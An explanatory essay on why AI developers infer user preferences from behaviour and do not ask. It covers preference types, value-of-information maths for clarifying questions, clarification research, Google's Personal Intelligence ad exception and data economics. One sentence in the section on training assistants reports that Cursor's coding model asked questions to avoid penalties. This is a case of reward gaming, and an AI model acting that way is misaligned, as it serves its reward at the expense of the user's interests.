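# Why AI developers infer what users want instead of asking them

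## Asking users and inferring what they want

Developers of AI assistants, search engines and video feeds need some idea of what each user wants. They can ask, through ratings, surveys, settings and questions, or infer it from what people do, such as which links they open, how long they watch and what they buy. Early recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, relied on star ratings, and later ones relied much more on behaviour. Developers of AI assistants now face the same choice.

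Suppose a traveller tells an assistant to book three nights in Lisbon and doesn't mention a budget. The assistant can ask for one, which takes the traveller a few seconds and perhaps some thought, since many people don't have a figure ready. Or it can look up what the traveller paid on the last few trips and stay close to that. The traveller then doesn't have to answer a question, but the past prices may not reflect their own budget if an employer paid for those trips.

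In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets users connect Gmail, Google Photos and other services to the Gemini assistant and Google Search so that these can look up information about them. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the example of a user asking for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. Gemini searches recent emails for the reservation, checks past restaurant bookings to gauge the person's taste, and can draw on saved places, earlier chats, search queries and YouTube history. Google promotes the product in *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* by telling users, "You don't have to constantly explain your preferences".

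*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark for travel assistants, gives a simulated user a profile that the assistant cannot see. The profile includes a preferred type of hotel, favourite cuisines and whether children are coming along. The simulated user never volunteers any of this, so the assistant can learn it only by asking.

*Explicit elicitation* means asking people what they want, in any form. *Passive inference* means working out what they want from what they do, without asking them. The recorded actions used as evidence, such as a click, a watched minute or a past booking, are *behavioural signals*, which recommender researchers call implicit feedback. The term "implicit preference" is used in different ways. In the travel benchmark, it means a preference that the user knows about but hasn't mentioned. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, uses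 it for a preference that the developer infers from behaviour or context.

### Cases between asking and inferring

The two methods differ mostly in the user's intention. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker define explicit feedback as a deliberate and unambiguous assessment, and implicit feedback as everything else a person does from which a system can estimate what they like. They add that the two form a continuum, and their examples support this. They first count a browser bookmark in a folder named "My Favorites" as an explicit statement, but a few lines later they say no bookmark is explicit, because the person who saves it is not trying to inform anybody. They concede that the same objection might apply to star ratings, which some people use as a private reminder of what they have seen.

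AI assistants produce many of these mixed cases. A thumbs-up is deliberate, which puts it near the asking end, but the developer still has to guess whether the user liked the answer's facts, tone or brevity. A correction typed into the chat is much more informative. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example "Remember, I prefer window seats", which states a preference as plainly as a survey answer would, though the user offers it without being asked, after the assistant has made a mistake.

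A remembered remark is harder to classify as asked or inferred. Someone who mentions a son's nut allergy while asking for a recipe is deliberately stating a fact to get a better recipe. If the assistant stores the remark and uses it weeks later to rule out hotels, it is inferring that the allergy matters there too. A single scale from "asked" to "inferred" hides the difference between how much the person meant to tell and how far the developer has to reason from it.

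### What people choose, say and stand by

Asking and inferring are both ways to learn a user's preferences, but "preference" can mean at least three things. Take a woman whose last six hotel bookings were cheap rooms beside an airport. Her *revealed preference*, the one her choices seem to show, is for rooms like these. If someone asks, she says she likes small hotels in the old part of town, which is her *stated preference*. Suppose she then looks at the prices, thinks about what her trips are for, and decides to keep the airport rooms for work and pay for the old town when her children come. That is her *endorsed preference*, the one she would stand by after reflection, and neither her bookings nor her quick answer showed it.

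*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that revealed preference has practical advantages, since the data are accessible and welfare economists have long studied the approach. But people's choices give evidence only about options they encounter in real life. If nobody has offered the traveller an old-town room at a price she could afford, her bookings give no evidence about whether she would take it. The paper also describes the satisfaction of revealed preferences as at best a very weak proxy for happiness or autonomy.

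*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot establish both what a person prefers and how rationally they choose. Developers therefore have to assume something about one of the two, however much data they have. The airport bookings could come from a traveller who wants airport hotels and chooses well, or from one who wants the old town but always books too late. A longer list of bookings may fit both equally well.

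Stated preferences have their own defects. The same paper points out that people may not report honestly and that the wording of a question can shift the answer. People may also be bad at putting their wishes into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this directly. In the experiment, 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted each person's choices in 13 new pairs, once from the earlier choices and once from the written instructions. It was right 74% of the time from the choices and 71% from the instructions. It needed only two observed choices to predict as well as it did from the instructions.

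The three-point gap is not large, and much of it seems to come from the difficulty of writing instructions. When an AI wrote them instead, they worked about as well as the choice data, so the information could be put into words. Choices gave better predictions for about half the subjects, instructions did for a quarter, and for a quarter it made no difference. Most subjects could not tell which method worked better for them. When Ellis and Huang let them pick an agent to act for them, they chose the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

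The experiment is weaker evidence about the hotel case than it might seem. It scored both methods against what people later chose, so it measured revealed preference but not endorsement. The subjects also knew that their choices would go to an AI agent, which people rarely have in mind when booking a room. And the agent couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the experiment tested only a one-off written brief, which is a fairly weak form of asking.

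Endorsed preference is the hardest of the three to measure. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a formal definition. Let τ be the course of events that an interaction with an AI system produces, and θ the preferences the person holds at the end of it. A function D(τ; θ) measures the person's dissatisfaction on looking back, which is high when they would have preferred some readily available alternative to what happened. A tolerance ε sets how much dissatisfaction is acceptable. The definition allows for experiences that please in the moment but disappoint later, and for difficult ones that turn out to be worth it. Used alone, it would give a very good score to a system that reshaped people's tastes to fit its own output. The paper makes it one requirement among others.

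People may also have no endorsed preference until they reflect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on older psychological research to argue that people in unfamiliar situations form preferences by thinking them through, and rarely have them already. If so, a good question has an advantage over a log of past behaviour because it can prompt this thinking, though a hurried question about budget probably won't.

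### Asking for a preference and asking for permission

Asking users what they want, such as how much to spend or which part of town they prefer, is different from making a *permission request*, which asks whether the company may collect or use their data. For Personal Intelligence, Google makes a permission request but leaves out most of the preference questions. App connections are off by default. Eligible users see a card in the Gemini app that has no questions about hotels or budgets. According to Google, they can tap "Connect all", "Choose apps" or "Don't connect".

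Preference questions also demand more of users than permission requests do, because they take effort to answer and come up again with each new task. A permission request takes one tap, and the risk falls mainly on the company, which loses access to the data if the user refuses. If the user agrees, one approval can cover many products. The community news site anoni.net (2026) reports in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* that, according to Google's help page, connecting once opens Gmail and Photos to all of Google's Search services, including Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels and News. Google can therefore ask for permission once and ask fewer preference questions in each of those products.

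A company can also ask users what they want without asking for access to their data. A booking site with a form for budget, district and number of beds requires users to fill it in for every search, but has no need to request access to anyone's inbox. So when a company answers criticism by pointing out that a feature is opt-in, it addresses whether users gave permission, which is separate from whether the company knows what they want.

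### What companies do with the result

A company that has formed a view of what someone wants can use that view to adapt the product to that person, train a model that everyone will use, or sell advertising. Much of the information it uses is *inferred data*, meaning facts or guesses about a person that the company derived rather than got from that person directly.

One hotel booking can serve all three purposes. In an example attached to Google's privacy policy, Search uses a booking found in an email to suggest things to do nearby. This is adaptation, and the user can see the result and object to it. If a user connects their email to Search, Google may also use the data to improve its services for everyone, including by training generative models. Google does not train directly on the inbox, but it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Search draws from emails to answer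 questions. Citing Google's help page, anoni.net reports that when an email is short or very relevant, the summary may be the email itself.

Advertising came last. Until October 2026, Google's privacy policy ruled out personalized ads based on content from Drive, Gmail or Photos. *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026) compared the old and new wording, which now makes an exception for users who choose to share that content with other Google services that carry personalized ads. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) observed that people who are happy for Google to use a reservation to answer their question may not be happy for it to use the reservation to choose their ads. Google replied that connecting is entirely opt-in and that ads will not draw directly on the inbox or photo library. Its help page says of the summaries and inferences, "That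 same info may be used to show you ads". The exception was still in force in November, when *Don't want Google using your Gmail or Photos info for ads?* (Shah, 2026) explained how to opt out.

People who connected their email in the spring gave permission under a policy without the exception. The exception later expanded the permitted uses, and it now applies to these users unless they disconnect.

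Companies can target ads without a long personal history of the user. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI picks the ads on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans from the topic of the current conversation and leaves out past chats and memories. The user's request for help therefore also serves as the behavioural signal. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by October 2026, and the ads had reached 89 countries.

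### The claim that asking costs too much

The usual explanation for why companies infer what users want is that questions take effort to answer and can lose the company goodwill, while observation takes very little. Jannach and colleagues write that giving ratings is extra work and that users may see no immediate benefit from it. *Modeling User Preferences in Recommender Systems* (2014) classifies feedback partly by the cognitive effort it requires. For AI agents, *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* describes explicit signals as informative but sparse, and gives this sparseness as the reason developers turn to implicit ones.

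The effort and expense of asking may not be why developers infer what users want. The main rival explanation is that behavioural data accumulate anyway and earn money, and it predicts much the same conduct. Google would have a reason to process a hotel booking for its advertisers even if every user answered every question gladly and for free. Conversational assistants also cast some doubt on the first explanation, because they are already talking to the user and can ask about budget in a single line. If effort and expense were the whole explanation, one would expect these assistants to ask a good deal more than a video feed does.

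The inferences can also be wrong. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may suggest heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets to one for a brother's birthday, recommend the sequel to a book that the buyer returned the next day, or propose an anniversary dinner with a partner who has left. Users can spot and correct these mistakes, although Venkatachary concedes that Gemini sometimes misses the correction. It is much harder to catch an inference that accurately predicts what a person will do but misses what they would endorse. If an assistant keeps booking airport hotels for the woman with six airport bookings, she may well keep accepting them, and the assistant will record each acceptance as further evidence that she likes them.

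## When a question is worth its cost

In decision theory, asking a user is better than acting on a best guess only if the *value of information* exceeds the cost of the question. The value of information is how much the answer is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. The cost falls mostly on the user, who has to read the question, think about it, reply and wait.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, trace the idea to a 1961 textbook by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and to Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it out for an AI assistant. Let h be the conversation so far, a a possible question, o the user's answer, y the result the assistant delivers and U(y)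 what that result is worth to the user. The question is then worth

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

The last term is the expected worth of the assistant's best guess now. To compute the first term, we find the best result the assistant could deliver after each answer the user might give, then average the worth of those results over the answers.

If every answer would lead to the same action, the question is worth nothing, however much it reveals about the person. M R and colleagues describe someone who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both questions remove some uncertainty, but the one about the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

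Leaving aside its cost, a question can't lower an assistant's expected reward, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Formally, the expected reward of any single action is linear in the assistant's probabilities, so the expected reward of the best action is convex in them. The probabilities after the answer average out to the probabilities before it, so by Jensen's inequality, the expected reward of choosing after the answer is at least as high as that of choosing before it.

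Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this kind of reasoning to when software should interrupt people. Mixed-initiative software lets either the person or the program take the next step. M R and colleagues quote two of Horvitz's principles, which concern "uncertainty about a user's goals" and the use of "dialog to resolve key uncertainties", taking into account the drawbacks of the dialogue. A program that follows them will sometimes not ask a question even though it is unsure.

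### The Lisbon booking in numbers

Suppose there is a 0.8 probability that the traveller who wants three nights in Lisbon means the usual kind of cheap room, and a 0.2 probability that they want somewhere nicer because this trip is a holiday. The right booking is worth 10 units to the traveller and the wrong one 2. If the assistant books the usual kind of room without asking, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, the value is 10, so the question is worth up to 1.6. This equals the chance of a wrong guess, 0.2, multiplied by the loss from one, 8.

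Now suppose the traveller can correct a mistake by cancelling and rebooking, which reduces the value of the outcome by 1. Acting at once then yields 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.8, so the question is worth only 0.2. An assistant therefore has good reason to draft an email without asking how formal it should be, but to ask before paying for a room that the hotel won't refund.

The value of 9.8 depends on the traveller noticing every mistake. If half go unnoticed, acting without asking yields 9.1 and the question is worth 0.9. So corrections are a poor substitute for questions when the wrong choice looks acceptable, as airport hotels did to the woman who kept being offered them.

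Past behaviour lowers the value of a question in another way, by making the answer easier to predict. Suppose no correction is possible, but the traveller's earlier bookings raise the probability that they want the usual room from 0.8 to 0.95. Acting without asking then yields 9.6, and the question is worth 0.4. If the effort of answering counts as a loss of 0.5, the question is worth asking without the bookings but not with them, because the effort stays the same while the assistant has less to gain from the answer.

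This rule works only if the assistant's estimate of 0.95 is accurate. If an employer paid for the earlier trips, the true probability may still be 0.8. The assistant will then calculate that the question is worth 0.4 and skip it, when it was worth 1.6. A developer who overrates behavioural data will build an assistant that asks too little, even if it applies the rule perfectly.

Unreliable answers, by contrast, reduce a question's worth. If one answer in ten is wrong, because the traveller replies in a hurry or hasn't thought about it, the question's worth drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Once the bookings have raised the probability that the traveller wants the usual hotel to 0.95, such an answer is worth nothing, because even if the traveller asks for the nicer hotel, there is still about a 68% chance that they want the usual one. Few people would want an assistant to reason like this about their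 explicit instructions, which suggests that people value being obeyed in a way the calculation leaves out.

### The user's gain and the company's gain

So far the example has counted only the traveller's gains and losses. With no past data and no chance of correction, asking leaves the traveller 1.1 better off, after subtracting 0.5 for the burden of the question. Suppose the company that runs the assistant captures a tenth of this gain, or 0.11, perhaps because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions. If some people leave when an assistant starts asking them things, and the company loses an average of 0.2 per question from these abandoned sessions, asking leaves it 0.09 worse off, so it will have the assistant book the room without asking.

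More generally, the company asks only if s(V − c) > L, where s is the share of the user's gain that it captures, V is the value of the information, c is the question's burden on the user and L is the company's loss from abandoned sessions. With the same figures, the company asks only if V exceeds 2.5, which requires the likelier reading to have a probability below about 0.69. The traveller would want to be asked at any probability below about 0.94, so between about 0.69 and 0.94 the assistant doesn't ask even though the traveller would benefit from the question.

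These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them close the gap. The company would ask if it captured more than 18% of the traveller's gain, or if it lost less than 0.11 in abandoned sessions. A company can also ask more than its customers want. For example, one that has to refund every wrong booking might confirm details that its customers think obvious.

Research on clarification mostly leaves out this conflict. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues model the user and the assistant as sharing one reward. Their cost function includes the number of words the user reads and writes but has no term for lost sessions, and they treat the expense of computing as marginal. Their model is a sensible way to study what a helpful assistant should do, but it can't show what a company will choose to build.

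### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" as a default in the first version, from 2024. His *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that a later version changed this to "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

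An assistant that acts without asking can do better by stating its assumptions. For example, it can book the usual kind of room and mention that it assumed the usual price range. If this lets the traveller catch every mistake instead of half of them, the value of acting at once rises from 9.1 to 9.8.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example of a misunderstanding is an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". The instruction resembles the value-of-information rule because it focuses on assumptions that would change the action. But "as appropriate" leaves the model to decide how much uncertainty or harm justifies an interruption.

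OpenAI revised the Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people intend and prefer. In the Lisbon example, this is guidance on getting from 0.8 to 0.95.

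More guidance on using context doesn't necessarily lead to fewer questions, since a model can also learn from context that it has misjudged someone. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old.

The Spec also describes what OpenAI is aiming for, which may differ from what its models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's caveat that models in production "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier generation of models on 46 statements from a previous version of the Spec. OpenAI's models complied in about 76% of cases, as judged by an OpenAI model. The rate in ordinary use could be quite different, because the test set deliberately included prompts likely to produce violations.

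### Whether models ask when they should

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a procedure that makes a language model apply the value-of-information rule before it answers. It needs no extra training. On a question-answering task, the model lists five things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under each of the five interpretations, updates the scores and estimates how good its answer would then be. It subtracts a penalty that grows as a message exceeds a word budget. REVOIR makes a similar estimate for answering immediately, including the chance that the user will send a correction, and the model chooses the option with the higher total.

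The questions came from a set of 2,000 ambiguous ones, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering directly scored 0.495. An agent that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.619, so there was little room to improve. REVOIR, on a medium word budget, scored 0.544 after asking about four questions on average.

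When the simulated user could correct mistakes, REVOIR cut its questions from 3.95 to 1.73 per conversation, received 1.34 corrections and scored 0.562. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared this with a method that keeps asking until its uncertainty falls below a fixed threshold. That method's questions rose from 3.9 to 9.9, and it scored 0.541. It could not take into account that a correction might burden the user less than another question.

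On the same small model and without corrections, an ordinary agent that alternated reasoning with actions scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, about as well as REVOIR. But on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave more correct answers than every version of that agent.

The second task was cooking in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. Each simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score was the share of these preferences that the assistant satisfied. An assistant fine-tuned to ask good questions satisfied 44% for users unlike any in its training examples. REVOIR satisfied 49.5% without any examples, roughly matching an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. It reached 56% when given other users' preferences as examples, because knowing what other people tend to want improved its guesses about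 a new user.

Ordinary reasoning models did not discover the rule on their own. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini as a standard agent at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers infer that the model used the extra reasoning to compose an answer and hardly any to decide whether to ask. Other reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked few questions in any setting and almost none when it could expect corrections.

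This adds to the doubt about whether the burden of asking explains why assistants ask so little, because the models held back even when a question would have improved the result. They may have learned to do so from training that rewards finished answers, without anyone having considered the burden of a question. However, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested fairly small, cheap models, and the strongest ones may behave differently.

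For some questions, a model can also cover several possible meanings in one answer instead of asking or guessing. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with some reasoning turned on, answered the Santa question by listing the actors from four versions. Its direct answers scored higher than those from any method that asked questions, because the grading did not penalise length. This approach wouldn't work for the traveller, who needs only one hotel room.

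Simulated users may also be more careful than real ones. Nine people judged the final answers in a sample of the conversations and agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. In ten of the other cases, they accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected. Six of those ten answers looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. The sample is small, but it suggests that real people miss some mistakes that REVOIR assumes they will correct, so a question may be worth more than REVOIR estimates.

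### Training an assistant to ask better questions

M R and colleagues trained an assistant, Qwen3-8B, to ask users for missing details. They started with long descriptions of photographs and removed between 1 and 15 details from each. A language model rewrote what was left as a natural request for an image. The assistant could question a simulated user who had the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. Its reward was the share of the missing details that ended up in its final description. The assistant attempted each request 32 times, and training strengthened the behaviour in attempts that recovered more details than the average.

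On 78 new images, with one question allowed per missing detail, the untrained model recovered 28% of the details and the trained model recovered 78%. Without questions, they recovered 15% and 14%. Training therefore taught the model to ask better questions without making it better at guessing.

Depending on the reward, a model can learn to ask questions for reasons other than helping the user, as Cursor's coding model did when it asked questions to avoid penalties. M R and colleagues rewarded their assistant only for the details it recovered, so a question that recovered none earned nothing. But when the assistant could choose how many questions to ask, it usually stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number.

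They then tested the assistant on 76 people over 456 rounds. Each participant saw a target image, wrote a request for it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. With the trained assistant, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per round, compared with 4.9 with the untrained one, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. The final description also moved about twice as far towards a full description of the target. But questions were about 21 words longer and answers about 17 words longer, so people exchanged more words in total. Most of this research counts only the number of questions, which can miss some of the effort.

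M R and colleagues suspect that people stop when they feel they have said enough, and carry on while something important is missing. If so, a company's loss from abandoned sessions depends partly on the quality of its questions, and better questions could bring that loss below 0.11, the level at which asking becomes worthwhile in the Lisbon example. Their study offers only limited support for this, because they paid participants by the hour and promised a bonus for good results. Participants could also look at the target image throughout, so they always knew exactly what they wanted, unlike the traveller who has never thought about a budget.

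### Several agents and one person

A question that is a small burden on its own can become a large one when the same person is supervising several agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. Each agent has a task with one piece of information missing, such as the longest delivery time that a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search existing records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while it waits. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

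The model has four costs: delay for each period that a task is unfinished, a fee for each search, a fee for interrupting the manager with a question, and a fee for the manager's time in answering. Searching is the closest equivalent to inferring what someone wants, and it becomes less promising with every failure. If the information is in the records with probability p, and a search finds it with probability α when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures is

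q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has about a 4% chance.

Suppose an agent has already asked its manager a question and has no other work to do. If the manager is available half the time, and each period of delay and each answer carries a penalty of 1, a successful search saves 3 on average, 2 for the waiting and 1 for the answer. With a search fee of 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures. An agent that has not yet asked should do so immediately if the interruption fee is 1.5 or less, but only after three failed searches if the fee is 8.

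Having other work to do can make an agent ask sooner. An idle agent loses time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well search first. A busy agent can send the question and carry on. In one example, adding one unit of work raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer themselves can also make them ask sooner, while lowering the total cost. An assistant that asks more often is therefore not necessarily wasting its user's time.

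When several agents share a manager, every question also delays the others in the queue. Suppose two agents can only wait for the manager, who is available half the time, and each period of delay reduces the value of one task by 4 and the other by 1. The manager should answer the more urgent question first, and the other agent then waits two more periods on average, for a loss of 2. Wang and colleagues call this loss the price of shared attention. An agent that considers only its own task ignores this loss and tends to ask too often.

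They propose a policy that adds up these costs for every pair of tasks. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced the cost by 18% compared with always asking, and by 29% compared with searching once and then asking. Compared with agents that each behave as if they had the manager to themselves, it reduced the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

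Wang and colleagues also had a language model, gpt-6.1-sol, carry out purchasing tasks with a scripted manager. When the manager was rarely available and searching was expensive, their policy saved 11% on average over agents that ignored each other. Agents following the policy searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per set of four tasks, while the others asked all 4 questions and never searched. There were only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them. There was no saving when the manager was always available and searching was expensive, because asking every question was then the best policy.

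Searching is more reliable in the model than in real life. In the model, a search either fails visibly or returns the correct requirement, and an agent never acts on a guess. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real records can be out of date. If an assistant finds last year's budget in an old email, no failed search alerts it that the traveller now has more to spend.

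## Why behavioural data is cheap to collect and profitable to use

A booking site gets a traveller's past bookings for almost nothing because it has to record them anyway. A survey answer requires someone to write a question, interrupt a user and get a reply. Companies also pay people to judge a model's outputs, which avoids bothering users but costs much more per answer.

### What an answer costs

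LinkedIn limits how often it emails surveys to members because each one interrupts what they were doing. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules: a member must go 30 days between surveys and 90 days before getting the same one again. LinkedIn can survey each member about twelve times a year at most. The paper also cites an average response rate of 0.75% for online surveys, compared with 4.4% for postal ones. These figures are old, but at 0.75% a company needs to send about 133,000 invitations to get 1,000 answers.

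According to the Scottish Government's *Survey nonresponse research*, missing replies make an estimate less precise, but they bias it only if people's willingness to reply is related to what the survey measures. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* cites an estimate that bias may not appear until the response rate falls below 30%. Response rates for online surveys are far below that, and willingness to reply is often related to the subject. Duan and colleagues note, for example, that people who dislike change are more likely to answer a survey in the redesigned version of an app than in the old one.

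TikTok shows surveys between videos and corrects for differences in how likely users are to answer them. *USM* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates each user's probability of answering. TikTok then weights each answer by the inverse of that probability, so an answer from someone with a 1% chance of responding counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 10% chance. The method can't recover the views of people who never answer.

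AI assistants mostly collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who give such feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examines a coding assistant that Google provides to its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 developers exchanged about 36,000 messages with it and rated about 200, or 0.6%.

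Developers can get people to answer by paying them. Usually, a worker reads two outputs from a model and picks the better one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one comparison at between $1 and more than $10, while a judgement from another AI model costs less than a cent. A fairly small contract costs about $500,000 over six weeks, which at those prices would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 comparisons. Buyers often throw away much of the early data because of quality problems. The comparisons also become less useful as the model changes, since they work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

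Developers can spend less on human feedback by choosing what to ask people. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labelled most of the comparisons and people labelled only 6–7%. This raised the preference model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on one dataset and from 78.8% to 88.0% on another. Some of the money spent on human feedback therefore goes to labelling cases that a machine could have judged.

### What a log costs

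Nam and colleagues also tried to infer the developers' opinions without asking for them, by having a language model judge the tone of each follow-up message. They assumed that an annoyed reply meant the previous answer was bad. The model labelled about 7% of messages negative and 1% positive, or about 2,900 in total. When two of the researchers checked samples, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 69% of the positive ones. That implies roughly 2,400 correct labels, compared with 200 ratings.

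The model kept mislabelling pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers added a step to separate them from what the developer had written. Some noise in the labels can't be removed, because a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a wrong one.

Chang and colleagues used even fainter signals, recording the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of paid participants as they read chatbot answers. A model given only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a person preferred 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. To get usable data, they removed 24 of their 83 participants and 9.4% of the tasks. Mouse movements were less informative for short answers, which people can read without scrolling.

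Logs, like surveys, underrepresent some users. Someone who reads a newsletter every morning but never clicks on anything leaves little behavioural evidence. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building A News Recommender* (2025) cites these "passive" users as one reason to run surveys.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on storing logs, but they may not need to keep them for long. A study by Chiou and Tucker found little evidence that search results depend much on how long search engines keep their logs. Stored data also expose a company to leaks, lawsuits and demands for deletion, and a leak can reduce users' trust in it. In an experiment reported in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), people who used a personalized AI service offered more than the economically optimal price for a label guaranteeing that their data would not leak. Few companies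 could honestly give that guarantee, but the bids suggest that users care about security even when they choose personalization.

Most of these expenses are fixed or grow slowly, so logging one more click adds almost nothing to them. But each extra survey answer means interrupting a user again, and each extra comparison requires another payment. Logging therefore favours companies with many users, while a start-up with fifty customers could probably learn more by phoning ten of them.

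### Using the same data many times

Data are also unusual because using them doesn't use them up. Only one person can eat a given kilogram of rice, but any number of companies can train models on the same million images at once. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, build a model in which each unit sold also produces a piece of data, which in turn makes production more effective. In simplified form, a company's output is

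Y = (kY)^η ν, which gives Y = (k^η ν)^(1/(1−η))

where ν is its labour, k is the usable data per unit of output and η is the importance of data. If η is 0.2, doubling k raises output by about 15% directly. The extra output then generates more data, which brings the total gain to about 19%.

The company and its rivals would gain still more if they could use each other's data. But Jones and Tonetti show that companies may hoard data for fear that a competitor will use them to take over the market. Data are also worth less to the first buyer if the seller may sell them again, as *Non-Rival Data as Rival Products* (2025) describes. A large company avoids both problems by reusing data across its own products, as Google does with a hotel booking.

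In Jones and Tonetti's model, the outcome is close to the best possible if consumers own their data and sell it to many companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this works only if selling is easy. This remedy also takes effort, because someone would have to ask each consumer about each sale or design a system that makes asking unnecessary.

### How one person's data lower the price of another's

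Users of the same service often resemble each other, so data about one person helps predict what others will do. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how this lowers the price of everyone's data.

Suppose a platform wants to predict how much two travellers, Ana and Ben, will spend. The correlation between their spending habits is 0.9. Before the platform has any data, its squared error about each of them is 1. Each person's imperfect record reduces the error about that person by 0.5. A reduction of 1 is worth 1 to the platform, and the privacy lost is worth 1 to the person.

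If Ana alone sells her record, she needs at least 0.50 to compensate for the lost privacy. But if Ben sells his, the platform can already predict her fairly well. His record reduces the platform's error in predicting her by 0.9² / 2, or 0.405, and hers would then reduce it by only another 0.222. She will therefore accept 0.222, and so will Ben, for the same reason. The platform pays 0.44 for both records, less than the 0.50 it would have paid for one.

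Each of the two users loses 0.627 in privacy and receives 0.222. Both would be better off if neither sold, but neither gains by refusing alone. Even if they valued their privacy twice as highly, the platform would pay them 0.89 in total for information worth 1.25 to it, and the sale would go ahead although it did more harm than good. So people who give up their data for very little may still care about privacy but have little left to protect.

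The result depends on strong assumptions. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, and when several outcomes are stable, the one the platform prefers is assumed to occur. Ana and Ben could make the offer fail by agreeing to refuse it, but millions of users would find it much harder to coordinate.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) finds that the gap between what data are worth and what people get for them widens as the number of consumers grows, because each person adds less to what the company already knows. It also notes that people can benefit from data about others, as when one driver's location is used to warn another about traffic. In the paper's model, a data company whose consumers are similar prefers to sell anonymous data, which rules out personalized prices.

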